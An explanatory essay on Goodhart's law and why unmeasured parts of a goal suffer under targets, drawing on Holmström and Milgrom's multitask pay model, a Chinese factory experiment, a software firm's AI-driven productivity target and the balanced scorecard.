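# Why unmeasured goals suffer when a metric becomes a target, and whether added measures can protect them

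## What happens when a metric becomes a target

Goodhart's law is the observation that a number tends to become a worse guide once somebody attaches rewards to it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made it in 1975 about monetary policy, and people have since applied it to factories, schools, hospitals, police forces and AI systems. A related worry is that when an organisation rewards one part of a job, the parts that the number leaves out may lose effort, money or attention, even when everybody agrees that they matter.

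In a comment on the LessWrong post *The Importance of Goodhart's Law*, a user named pjeby described an internet provider that judged its customer-service and technical staff by the number of cases they closed. Staff began closing email cases without investigating them. A customer whose problem remained would write in again, creating a new case that a representative could also close without investigation and take credit for. Staff could therefore get more credit for leaving a problem unsolved than for solving it at the first attempt.

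pjeby persuaded the company to drop the count and built a replacement, "customer-satisfaction-waiting-hours". Each case piled up hours while its customer waited. The hours on a single case set its priority, and the total showed how much unfinished work the team was carrying. Staff could no longer close a case for good. They could mark it as probably done, but if the customer wrote back, the case jumped to its old place in the queue with all its hours intact. A false closure gained nothing, at least as long as the customer bothered to complain.

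This desk provides examples of all the terms needed for the wider question. The *goal* is what the person setting the target wants, including the parts nobody has written down. Here it is presumably customers whose connection works again and who stay with the company. A *metric* is an observable number that people treat as evidence about the goal. Cases closed was a harmless metric until the company began to judge people by it, which made it a *target*, a metric to which someone attaches reward, punishment, ranking or optimisation. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for a part of the goal that is hard to measure, as waiting hours stood in for satisfaction. An *unmeasured aspect* is a part of the goal that the target does not respond to. Investigation was an unmeasured aspect under the old count, because an hour spent tracing a fault earned the same credit as an instant click.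 The company may well have had records of how many customers wrote back, but those records changed nothing as long as nobody's standing depended on them.

Waiting time is still only a proxy. Microsoft's *the danger of surrogate metrics* gives the hypothetical example of a manager who cuts the average response time on a support forum from 36 hours to 12. Its answer to whether this fixed the problem is "who knows?", since a quick reply may not help anyone. pjeby's rule about reopening cases addresses only part of that difficulty. pjeby recalls that the hardest part was teaching new managers that they could not have a count per person and would have to look at the work itself. pjeby does not know how the system fared afterwards, so the story is good first-hand evidence of the damage but much weaker evidence that the remedy worked. Finding out would have taken a *held-out measure*, a measurement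 kept out of the target and used to check what happened to the goal, such as a survey of customers who had left.

### Where the idea comes from

Around 1970 Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, helped estimate how much money people in Britain would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. Goodhart recalls in the memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) that the relation looked stable. The Bank cited this as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending, because if the relation held, interest rates alone could control the money supply. The relation broke down within a couple of years. In 1972 and 1973 broad money, which includes interest-bearing bank deposits, grew far faster than the relation predicted. Goodhart attributes much of this to the reform. Banks were now free to compete, and they offered such high rates on large deposits that some borrowers could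 arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it straight back. The relation for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main gauge, stayed stable.

Similar relations broke down in most developed countries during those years, and the worst failure almost always involved the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. Goodhart summed up this pattern in a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference. In the reference entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart gives the wording as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes, and describes the law as based on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

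The psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar view from evaluating social programmes. In Campbell (2011), a reprint of a 1976 paper, he proposed that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure people will put on the indicator, and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was Chicago, where elaborate precautions protected the vote count and few protected the census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right to, because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, so people had always tried to corrupt them, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

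The most quoted version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) is about audit in British universities, and the sentence concerned examination performance. Her version is much broader than Goodhart's. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, objects that Goodhart was talking about statistical relations that policymakers use for control, and that plenty of targets remain good measures. A thermostat targets the temperature, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. The number of smallpox infections is a very good measure of progress against smallpox. Davies concludes that people should target what they care about rather than a convenient correlate.

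That advice is sound when a single measure covers the goal, and occasionally a proxy comes close. Another commenter on the LessWrong post cites Temple Grandin, who has written about counting the cattle that fall down on the way to slaughter. Cattle stay on their feet only if their genes, food, lighting and walking surface are all good enough, so one count reflects all of these. Most employers, schools and hospitals have no such number and have to settle for a correlate.

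### How the target displaces the goal

*The Importance of Goodhart's Law* gives an account of this process that its author labels speculative. Superiors want some goal, G, but cannot specify it, so they give their subordinates a simpler target, G*, which has so far tended to correlate with G. A few well-meaning subordinates see what the superiors want and suggest a better substitute, G**. Most people pursue G*, and over time they try every means of raising it. Those who pursue only G* gain an advantage over those who try to pursue both G* and G. Eventually, a high G* is almost no evidence of G.

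In this account, the harm comes mainly from competition and would occur even if no individual ever changed their habits. Suppose a support desk promotes whoever closes the most cases. People who close cases carelessly will rise, while those who investigate carefully will stall or leave. After some years, the careless closers will be running the desk and training the recruits, without anyone having planned it.

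One commenter objected that superiors usually do know what they want, but may be unable to put it into words, commit themselves to judging by it later, or afford to measure it. A police chief may know a safe neighbourhood from an unsafe one and still announce that pay will depend on hours worked and complaints lodged, because officers can check those figures but can't check whether the chief is judging sincerely. A bigger budget for measurement helps only when the obstacle is cost.

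The other objection is that the correlation need not collapse. Suppose nail factories are given a target for the number of nails they make, and they all switch to tiny nails. A factory that makes more nails than its neighbour still produces more value, so the number of nails and their value remain closely correlated across factories, even though every factory produces less value than it could. Checking that correlation would not reveal the problem.

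The story about the nails is doubtful. Campbell, drawing on Western studies of Soviet industry, reports as fact that factories made the largest nails when their target was in tons and the smallest when it was in number of items. One commenter traces the giant nail to a joke in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil* around 1960. The same commenter quotes the economist Alec Nove on less colourful cases that do seem to have happened, such as sheet glass that was too heavy and paper that was too thick when planners set output in tons.

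### Neglect, gaming and noise

People use Strathern's sentence for at least three different troubles, which have different causes and call for different remedies.

*Neglect* occurs when people put less effort into part of a goal because that part does not affect the target. Campbell describes an employment office, studied by the sociologist Peter Blau, that rated its staff by the number of cases they handled. Interviews became quick and ineffective. When staff were rated by the number of people they placed in jobs, they concentrated on the easiest cases and passed over those who most needed the service. They did not have to lie, since the interviews and placements were real. *Perversity in public service performance measurement*, a 2005 article, also examines why such systems go wrong "even when people operate with the best of intentions". Staff have limited hours, and economists have formally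 modeled how they divide their effort when they are paid for only some tasks.

*Gaming* means raising the metric by actions that add nothing to the goal, such as closing the same unsolved complaint a second time. Campbell reports another example from research on American police departments, where superiors watched the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, and the researcher believed that many of these confessions were false. False confessions raised the rate while the real culprits stayed free. Goodhart points out in *Goodhart's law* that those who set a target often want to show that people are meeting it, so they may overlook manipulation.

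Neglect and gaming can be hard to tell apart. An IT support worker complained to the advice columnist in *The Kollected Kode Vicious* about an employer that counted closed tickets. The worker said it was easy to game the count by taking a lot of trivial tickets and closing them quickly to "look like a rock star". But the trivial tickets do get fixed, which helps the people who filed them. The harm falls on people with difficult problems, so this is mostly a case of neglect.

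*Noise* is variation in a metric that the person or system under judgement does not control. It makes extreme scores overstate the goal even if everyone is honest and diligent. The representative with the highest tally in a given month is probably good at the job, and probably also drew easy cases. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, write the metric as M = G + noise. If the goal and the noise vary independently along bell curves, and the noise averages zero, the best estimate of G for someone with score m is

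average + [var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise))] × (m − average).

When luck accounts for half of the variance, a representative who closes 20 more cases than average probably deserves credit for about 10 of those extra cases. High scorers are still better than low scorers on average, but by less than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric. It may also have contributed to Goodhart's original observation. Central banks tended to choose whichever measure of money had shown the most stable relation to incomes, and some of that stability was probably luck that would not have lasted anyway.

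Manheim and Garrabrant call this the *regressional* form of Goodhart's law and distinguish three others. In the *extremal* form, selection pushes the metric into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. In the *causal* form, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between metric and goal, as when someone picks a site for its wind speed and then builds so many windmills that they slow the wind. In the *adversarial* form, other agents with aims of their own exploit the metric. Neglect by employees best fits the adversarial form, though the employees may mean no harm. Much depends on *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard and how skilfully someone or something pursues the target.

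Of these problems, neglect affects unmeasured goals most directly. Audits can catch false confessions and larger samples can reduce the effect of luck, but neither gives an honest employee a reason to spend time on work that the metric doesn't count.

### Two claims

The first claim is that making a metric a target harms the parts of the goal it doesn't measure. Rewarding improvement in a metric draws effort towards it, and some of that effort would otherwise have gone to the unmeasured parts. The harm should grow as the pressure to improve the metric increases.

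The second claim is that measurable proxies can cover those aspects, because anything important leaves traces, so whoever sets the target can find a proxy for the neglected part and reward that too. Campbell was among those who assumed that several imperfect indicators would ease the problem, but he noted that an earlier writer, Ridgway, doubted it. According to a summary by the accounting professor James Martin, Ridgway discussed cases in 1956 where single, multiple and composite measures all harmed an organisation's overall performance.

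## Workers pushed to produce more

Economists worked out a mathematical version of the first claim to understand pay. Bengt Holmström, who later won a Nobel prize for work on contracts, encountered the problem at 23, when a Finnish conglomerate sent him to its factories to collect data for a computer model of its investment plans. Holmström (2016) recalls in *Pay For Performance and Beyond* that the factory staff wanted to know which numbers would win their own plans a good share of the money. He advised the company to drop the model.

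Early theories of incentives treated work as a single quantity, effort. In these theories, paying for results increases effort, and the main drawback is that results depend partly on luck, so the worker bears some risk. By that reasoning, firms should use incentive pay far more than they do. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) explained much of the gap with a model in which the worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. A reward for one task then also affects how the worker divides time among all of them. The paper's leading example was teachers whose pay depends on test scores, but the model fits any job in which quantity is easier to measure than quality.

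### From effort to pay

Suppose a worker packs clocks, putting effort t₁ into packing quickly and t₂ into packing carefully. The employer gains B(t₁, t₂) from this effort, and the worker bears C(t₁, t₂) in tiredness and boredom. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so a worker on a fixed wage still puts some effort into both.

The employer cannot see effort directly. What the employer sees is a count of packed clocks, x = t₁ + noise, where the noise comes from things like jammed machines and bad cartons. There is no such signal for care. Pay follows a straight line, a × x + β, where β is the fixed wage and a is the piece rate. The worker picks t₁ and t₂ to maximise

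a × t₁ + β − C(t₁, t₂) − ½ × r × a² × σ².

The last term is the loss from uncertainty. It grows with the worker's dislike of risk, r, and the variance of the noise, σ².

The fixed wage β only moves money from one party to the other and has no effect on effort. The best piece rate is therefore the one that makes the joint gain of employer and worker as large as possible, which is the value B minus the cost C minus the price of uncertainty. If the worker does some of both tasks, that rate is

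a = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r × σ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of speed and one more unit of care are worth to the employer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast each task gets more tiring as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ measures how much more tiring an extra unit of care becomes when the worker speeds up. The tasks are *substitutes* if C₁₂ is positive, so that doing more of one makes the other more tiring, and *complements* if it is negative and the effect is reversed.

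The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much care the worker gives up for each extra unit of speed. The numerator is the value of an extra unit of speed minus the value of the care it displaces. The denominator reduces the reward to allow for risk. C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂ is the rise in the piece rate needed to get one more unit of speed. When that rise is large, or the count is very noisy, a piece rate makes the worker's pay depend heavily on luck and produces little extra work.

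The interaction that matters here, C₁₂, is in the worker's costs and depends on whether packing fast makes it harder to pack carefully. The model has no matching term for how speed and care combine in the final product, though an employer might reason that the two are inseparable for profit, since a broken clock is worthless however quickly it was packed.

The restriction to straight-line pay is less arbitrary than it looks, because Holmström and Milgrom had shown in an earlier paper that such pay is the best form of contract in a version of the model where the worker adjusts effort continuously and can watch the results come in. They think the model best suits piece rates and commissions over a month or a quarter, and they admit to stretching it beyond those cases.

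### A worked example

Let the packer's cost be

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 3t₁ − 3t₂.

The squared terms make each task more tiring the more of it the packer does. The term ½t₁t₂ makes the two tasks substitutes, and the last two terms are the satisfaction of doing the job. The packer adds speed until another unit costs exactly the piece rate, and adds care until another unit costs nothing:

t₁ + ½t₂ − 3 = a

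t₂ + ½t₁ − 3 = 0

Solving the two equations gives t₁ = 2 + 4a/3 and t₂ = 2 − 2a/3. On a fixed wage, with a = 0, the packer puts in 2 units each of speed and care. A piece rate of 1.5 changes this to 4 units of speed and 1 of care. The employer's count doubles, but the employer cannot tell from it that care has halved.

Suppose a unit of speed is worth 1 to the employer and a unit of care is worth b. In this example C₁₁ and C₂₂ both equal 1 and C₁₂ equals ½, so without noise the best piece rate is 1 − b/2. The right-hand columns below show the joint gain of employer and worker for different values of b.

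| Piece rate | Speed (t₁) | Care (t₂) | Joint gain if b = 0 | Joint gain if b = 1 | Joint gain if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 8.5 | 10.17 | 11.83 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 8.67 | 10 | 11.33 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10.5 |

An employer who forgets about care will choose a piece rate of 1. If care is worth 2 a unit, that employer would have done better to pay a fixed wage. At a rate of 1.5, the work is worth the same as it was without a piece rate (4 + 2 instead of 2 + 4), but the packer's effort costs 1.5 more. For b above 2, the formula gives a negative rate, which means charging the packer for packing quickly. The packer could avoid the charge by holding back some finished clocks, so in practice the lowest rate the employer can set is zero.

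Noise pushes the rate down further. With b = 1 and r × σ² = 4, the best rate drops from 0.5 to 0.125.

Care falls under every positive piece rate in the table, yet when b = 1 a small piece rate is still worth having. A target can therefore damage something it leaves out and still be worthwhile. Judging it requires knowing how much the lost part was worth compared with the gain, and b is usually unknown.

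The result turns round if the tasks are complements. Perhaps a packer who learns the right way to fold a carton both works faster and breaks fewer clocks. Let the cost be

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² − ½t₁t₂ − t₁ − t₂.

On a fixed wage the packer again puts in 2 units of each. A piece rate of 1.5 now raises speed to 4 units and care to 3, although the employer still pays nothing for care. The best rate without noise becomes 1 + b/2, so the more the employer values the unmeasured task, the more it should pay for the measured one. The first claim therefore holds for substitutes but not for complements.

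### Why a builder might get no bonus for punctuality

Home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and can be very disruptive. Contracts for commercial buildings often include one. Holmström and Milgrom offer an explanation in their first proposition, which uses an extreme case of their model.

A contractor divides effort between punctuality, which the homeowner can measure, and courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, which the homeowner can't. Holmström and Milgrom assume that the contractor cares only about the total effort, so an hour is equally tiring whichever task it goes to. They also assume that the contractor will work up to some total, T, without extra pay, and that the job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the unmeasurable part gets no effort, however punctual the contractor is.

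Under these assumptions the best contract is a fixed price with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. Holmström and Milgrom prove this by considering zero, positive and negative bonuses. With no bonus, the contractor works T hours and doesn't care how he divides them, so he may as well follow the homeowner's wishes, and the job has some value. With even a tiny positive bonus, he earns extra for hours spent on punctuality but not for hours spent on detail, which are just as tiring. He therefore spends no time on detail, and the job is worthless. With a negative bonus, he ignores the schedule and works at most T hours, which is worse for the homeowner than T hours divided sensibly.

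These are strong assumptions. In the packing example, care declined gradually as the piece rate rose, because the tasks were imperfect substitutes. Here care drops to zero at once, because hours are perfectly interchangeable and the contractor gets nothing else from doing the job well. Most real contractors take some pride in their work and want the homeowner to recommend them to the neighbours, both of which would weaken the result. Holmström and Milgrom also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design and each change would cancel the deadline. Their own explanation for the commercial contracts is that commercial construction is more standardised, so buyers can specify and check quality and then safely pay for speed as well.

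### Remedies that need no new measure

The 1991 paper is mostly about what an employer can do without a way of measuring care, though the natural response to these problems is to find one.

One option is to reward the measured task less. An employer can encourage a task by paying for it or by paying less for whatever competes with it, but only the second is possible if nobody can measure the task. Holmström and Milgrom think this is why piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and why the firms that use them often monitor quality closely. The drawback is that workers produce less. In the table, an employer with b = 2 who pays a fixed wage has to accept a packer who could work much faster.

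Another option is to split the job. If different people make the product and maintain the machines, the first group can earn a high piece rate without ruining the machines. Holmström and Milgrom model an employer dividing many small tasks between two identical workers, and find that it is best to give each task to only one of them. One worker gets all the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and the other gets the tasks that are hard to measure, with weaker incentives and a lighter load. They warn that the model exaggerates how freely a firm can regroup tasks. For example, a firm can't make one packer responsible for speed and another for care when both are packing the same clock.

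Rules can also partly replace incentive pay. An office that can't measure what its clerks achieve can forbid personal phone calls, which leaves the clerks with fewer attractive alternatives to their work. In the model, such bans are more useful when the reward for the main job is weaker, so a salesperson on commission should have more freedom during the day than a bureaucrat on a fixed salary. On this account, much of the rigidity of bureaucracies is a sensible response to poor measurement. An employer may even ban worthwhile activities if they would take up too much of a worker's time.

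Finally, the employer can let workers take the gains and losses from the part of the job they would otherwise neglect. Holmström and Milgrom point to burger chains, which at the time owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee kept at least 90% of sales and also stood to gain or lose from the restaurant's future value, so a strong incentive to sell was fairly unlikely to make them neglect that value. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay, even though the restaurants were otherwise much the same.

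The 1991 paper's evidence for these remedies consists mostly of patterns like this one. Anderson and Schmittlein provide a more systematic example in their research on electronics firms, some of which used their own sales staff in one district and independent agents in another. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard it was to measure what each salesperson had sold. That fits the theory, but Holmström and Milgrom have two explanations for it. Employing salespeople may keep them from neglecting customer goodwill, which belongs to the firm, or it may help the firm stop them from selling other companies' products.

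Looking back after 25 years, Holmström concluded that strong financial incentives inside firms can be very dysfunctional, and that it is sometimes best not to pay for performance at all. His example was the American bank Wells Fargo, where bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. That is gaming, whereas his model explains why an honest but busy worker neglects some tasks. The BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, another scandal in his lecture slides (Holmström, 2018), fits the model better. He attributes the spill to excessive incentives for output at the expense of safety.

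### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

Testing the model in a real workplace requires measuring quality without the workers' knowledge. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports such a test in five factories in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012. The 126 workers did simple jobs such as packing alarm devices, finishing wall clocks and fitting parts into clock modules. The factories counted each person's output. They inspected at most 5% of the goods and didn't record who had made them, so workers risked little by being careless.

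The economists hired inspectors who checked every item in secret, either out of the workers' sight or after the workers had gone home, and traced each mistake to the person who made it. These inspections were what this report calls a held-out measure. The workers did not know they were in an experiment.

Sessions typically lasted three days. The first day provided a baseline. On the second, a random half of the workers got a letter offering a bonus for every item above an hourly target, which the economists set at about 24% above average output. The other half got a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. On the third day the groups swapped. The bonus was generous, averaging about 40% of a day's normal pay in one session.

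Output rose by about 26% over the baseline under the bonus and by about 9% with the encouraging letter alone, so the money itself added about 16%. Comparing each worker with herself, Hong and colleagues estimate that the bonus also increased the defect rate, by 72% relative to the letter. Using the same method, they detected no increase in defects from the letter alone, so these workers could evidently speed up somewhat without getting sloppier.

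The direction of the effect looks solid, but the exact figure of 72% is much less certain. Workers made only 0.9% of possible mistakes in the baseline hours, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus, and the difference between the letter and the bonus falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.06). These averages mix different factories and jobs, so comparisons within workers are preferable. But those comparisons use the logarithm of the defect rate, and about a quarter of the hours had no defects. Since zero has no logarithm, Hong and colleagues added 0.0000001 to every rate. On that scale the step from no defects to one is enormous, so the estimate can depend heavily on how often people made any mistake at all. They report that the size of the added number makes no difference to their conclusions and that plain defect rates show an effect in the same direction.

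Under the bonus, output rose by much more than defects did, so the workers produced more even with the defects subtracted. Whether the employer came out ahead depends on b, the cost of a faulty alarm once it reaches a customer.

The effect also differed greatly between factories. In the three where workers normally earned a fixed hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29% over the letter, while the defect rate rose by an estimated 97%. In the other two, where workers already earned piece rates, output rose by less than 4% and defects didn't change significantly. The published version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), likewise reports a significant trade-off only for workers on fixed wages.

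Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already producing nearly as much as they could. If so, the workers may also have sacrificed quality long before the experiment. The experiment can't show whether they did, because the factories made different products and their defect rates aren't comparable. Because the factories differed in this way and nobody assigned them to pay systems at random, something other than the pay system may account for the difference between the two groups.

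Earlier studies had mostly found weaker trade-offs or none. Hong and colleagues think this is because somebody was watching quality in many of them, even if nobody paid for it. Workers in a well-known study of windscreen installers earned a piece rate but had to redo faulty installations at their own cost. Two of the team, Tanjim Hossain and John List, had run an earlier experiment in one of the same five factories. Managers could see the quality of the work, and a bonus for quantity did no visible harm. In another earlier experiment, paying academic referees to meet a deadline made them faster. Their recommendations got no worse, and the editor who received them knew who the referees were. Their reports to the authors, which were anonymous, got slightly shorter.

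This bears on the first claim because it suggests that an aspect of a job can be left out of the target and still be fairly safe, provided that people expect someone to notice. Hong and colleagues advise employers who can't pay for every part of a job to at least try to observe the unrewarded parts, and perhaps to publish what they find. However, the test lasted only a few days in a factory, so it can't show whether workers would stay careful if careless workers faced no consequences month after month.

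### A software company that doubled its output

The most detailed recent case covers more than two years at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program. Colleagues normally review, comment on and approve it before anyone merges it into the product.

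*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is based on the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The officer's own metric rose by a factor of 2.31, so the company hit its target two months early.

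Although the number of pull requests doubled, He and colleagues found no sign of crude gaming, such as splitting one change into several. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the share of very small ones fell. New features and bug fixes increased by more than pull requests as a whole. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These checks don't measure the value of the added code, and AI tools may just write wordier code than people do.

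They also checked whether worse code was getting through. If it were, developers would probably revert (undo) more of it later, but the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Developers were somewhat more likely to open a bug fix in the week after merging AI-written code. They were also more likely to open a new feature, by almost the same margin, so they were probably just busier.

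But the load on each reviewer roughly doubled, because the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

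The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comments. Reviews with comments also got slower. The slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the rise in volume, and about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by sending fewer changes through human review.

This case only partly matches the packing example, with writing code as speed and reviewing as care. In the model, the worker takes effort away from the unmeasured task, but here developers as a group reviewed more than before. If 39% of pull requests drew a human comment before, and 21% of 3.1 times as many did afterwards, the number that drew one rose by about two-thirds. The amount of code to review grew much faster, because there were about three times as many pull requests and each was longer.

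The target was also probably not to blame. Output barely changed when the officer announced the target. It rose when each developer started using AI tools and kept rising with use, while light users gained no more than colleagues who used none, although all faced the same target. He and his colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to individual developers' use of AI, and can't say how much of the remainder is also due to AI. A tool that makes code much easier to write would probably have overloaded the reviewers even without a target.

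Reports from elsewhere support that reading. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed 24 more. The interviewees described heavier review loads, larger pull requests and developers who took less responsibility for their code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects, which have no single chief technology officer. It found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and that the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very prolific accounts may explain it.

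The company's experience is weak evidence that targets cause neglect, but much better evidence of how little can be learned from a target metric. Anyone who tracked only merged pull requests would have seen a complete success, and the count would have looked the same if every reviewer had read every line.

It is still unclear whether the thinner reviewing did any harm. He and colleagues regard their results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Counts of reverts and quick fixes don't capture outages, or code that works today but will be hard to change in three years. They also depend on somebody noticing a fault, which may happen less often when fewer people read the code. Reviewing has other purposes too, such as teaching colleagues how the program works. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, half of those asked said that reviews had become less useful for learning new approaches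 to coding, while 28% disagreed. But 71% said that their reviewing had shifted towards larger questions such as design and intent, and some interviewees were glad to leave small errors to AI. A reviewer who makes fewer comments may be doing the job better if they spend less time on missing semicolons and more on whether the feature should exist.

He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside the target for output. A coverage target, though, would give a silent approval the same credit as an hour of careful reading. The developers in the other survey favoured changes such as giving reviewers more support and moving some of the checking back to authors, which are closer to Holmström and Milgrom's remedies. Newman and colleagues recommend, for example, that authors work through an AI review of their own code before asking a colleague to look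 at it. That makes each pull request a little more work for the person who gets the credit for it. AI review alone doesn't seem to be enough, since the developers who used it found it no easier to keep up.

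## The balanced scorecard and the case for measuring everything that matters

He and colleagues advised software companies to set a target for code review alongside the one for output. To *absorb* an aspect of the goal in this way is to add a proxy for it to the target, so that people get credit for it too. A company could presumably go on to absorb maintainability, teaching and whatever else matters, until its target covered the whole goal.

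Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who helps companies put numbers on things they regard as intangible, makes the most confident case that this is possible. His book *How to Measure Anything* opens with the claim that people can measure anything they can observe. In his sense, a measurement has to reduce uncertainty but doesn't have to be exact. He argues that if something matters, it must make an observable difference, since otherwise it is hard to see why anyone would care about it. Observing that difference provides information about the thing, even if nobody can observe it directly. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hubbard pointed out that physicists also measure the mass of an electron indirectly.

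In *Explaining 'How to Measure Anything'* (2014), an article in the magazine Analytics, Hubbard and Douglas Samuelson list things that seemed virtually impossible to measure until somebody measured them, such as drought resilience in the Horn of Africa. They argue that managers need less data than they think, and that five observations can sometimes reduce uncertainty substantially. Hubbard's firm examined more than 80 major decisions and found that its clients had almost never measured what they most needed to know. Managers tended not to measure what they knew least about, a pattern Hubbard calls the "measurement inversion". This evidence comes from a firm that sells measurement, but if it is right, many aspects of a job go unmeasured out of habit, and even a crude proxy for them would be valuable.

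This is a strong argument for measuring to make decisions. A shop owner who phones five customers this week will probably learn something about how courteous the staff are. But if the owner pays the staff according to those calls, the staff have a reason to influence what the customers say. Hubbard and Samuelson write about measuring in order to decide, and their article doesn't discuss people who change their behaviour because of the measurement.

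Andrew Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, suggested in his book *High Output Management* that managers pair measures when improving one tends to worsen the other, such as output and defects, and judge people on both. The factories in Fujian could have done this, but they would have had to pay for the kind of thorough inspections that the economists carried out in secret. Occasionally one number is enough, as with Temple Grandin's count of cattle that fall on the way to slaughter.

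### The scorecard and the missing score

The balanced scorecard, which Robert Kaplan and David Norton introduced in 1992, is the best-known attempt to measure everything that matters in a business. A company that adopts it keeps its financial figures and adds measures of how customers see the company, how well its internal processes work, and how well it is learning and growing, for example by improving its employees' skills. In surveys from the early 2000s, 26% of firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland and 44% of firms in North America used the scorecard.

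Kaplan (2010), in *Conceptual Foundations of the Balanced Scorecard*, traces the idea to a project at General Electric in the 1950s. Staff recommended judging each division on its profitability and seven other criteria, including public responsibility and the balance between short-range and long-range objectives. The company never built these into its incentives. Courts later convicted several of its units of fixing prices, and the units' managers blamed pressure for short-term profits.

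Kaplan's other cautionary case is Analog Devices, a semiconductor company with an elaborate scorecard for quality. In 1990 its vice-president for quality told Kaplan and Norton's research group that every quality measure on the scorecard had improved dramatically, but that the share price had fallen by nearly 70% in three years. Kaplan thinks part of the trouble was that nothing on the scorecard connected better manufacturing with what customers valued, so the company never turned its improvements into sales. This is only one company, and share prices fall for many reasons, but if Kaplan is right, Analog Devices measured a great deal and still left out something important.

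The economist Michael Jensen objected that a balanced scorecard "gives no score". A manager with twenty measures and no weights can't tell whether to give up a little customer satisfaction for a little more profit. Kaplan agrees that a company has to weight the measures if it wants to base bonuses on them. But he thinks a scorecard has other uses, and compares it to the instruments in a cockpit. Few passengers would want a pilot to fly by a single dial showing a weighted average of altitude, remaining fuel and distance from other aircraft, even if the pilot had every incentive to arrive safely.

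### When several measures add up to the goal

Economists and accounting researchers have worked out when a set of weights would combine measures into the single score Jensen wanted and also reward the right things. Feltham and Xie published the basic result in 1994, and Baker later gave it a geometric form. Budde (2007) applied it to scorecards in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*.

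Suppose a job consists of several activities, a₁, a₂ and so on. Each unit of activity i adds dᵢ to the employer's goal, so the total value of the work is

V = d·a = d₁a₁ + d₂a₂ + … + dₙaₙ.

The employer can't base pay on V itself, but has several measures. Each one responds to the activities in its own way:

Pⱼ = yⱼ·a + noise.

The numbers in yⱼ are the measure's *sensitivities*. A count of restocked shelves is highly sensitive to restocking and not at all to courtesy. Pay is a fixed wage plus s₁P₁ + s₂P₂ + … + sₘPₘ, where each s is the weight on one measure. The burden of effort on the employee is ½a·a, or half the sum of the squared activity levels, so doing one activity never makes another more tiring.

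The employee extends each activity until another unit costs as much as it earns. This leads to

a = s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₘyₘ.

The joint gain of employer and employee, d·a − ½a·a, is largest when a = d. So the measures reproduce the goal exactly when the employer can find weights for which

d = s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₘyₘ.

The goal has to be a weighted sum of the measures' sensitivities. No single measure needs to resemble the goal, and some weights can be negative.

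If no weights satisfy the equation, the employer can still choose the ones that come closest. *Congruity* is the joint gain under those weights divided by the joint gain when a = d. It runs from 0, when the measures are unrelated to the goal, to 1, when their weighted sum reproduces it. If d and the weighted sum are drawn as two arrows, congruity is the squared cosine of the angle between them. The number of measures doesn't matter in itself. Grandin's count alone could have a congruity close to 1 if it responds to each cause of a fall roughly in proportion to how much that cause matters.

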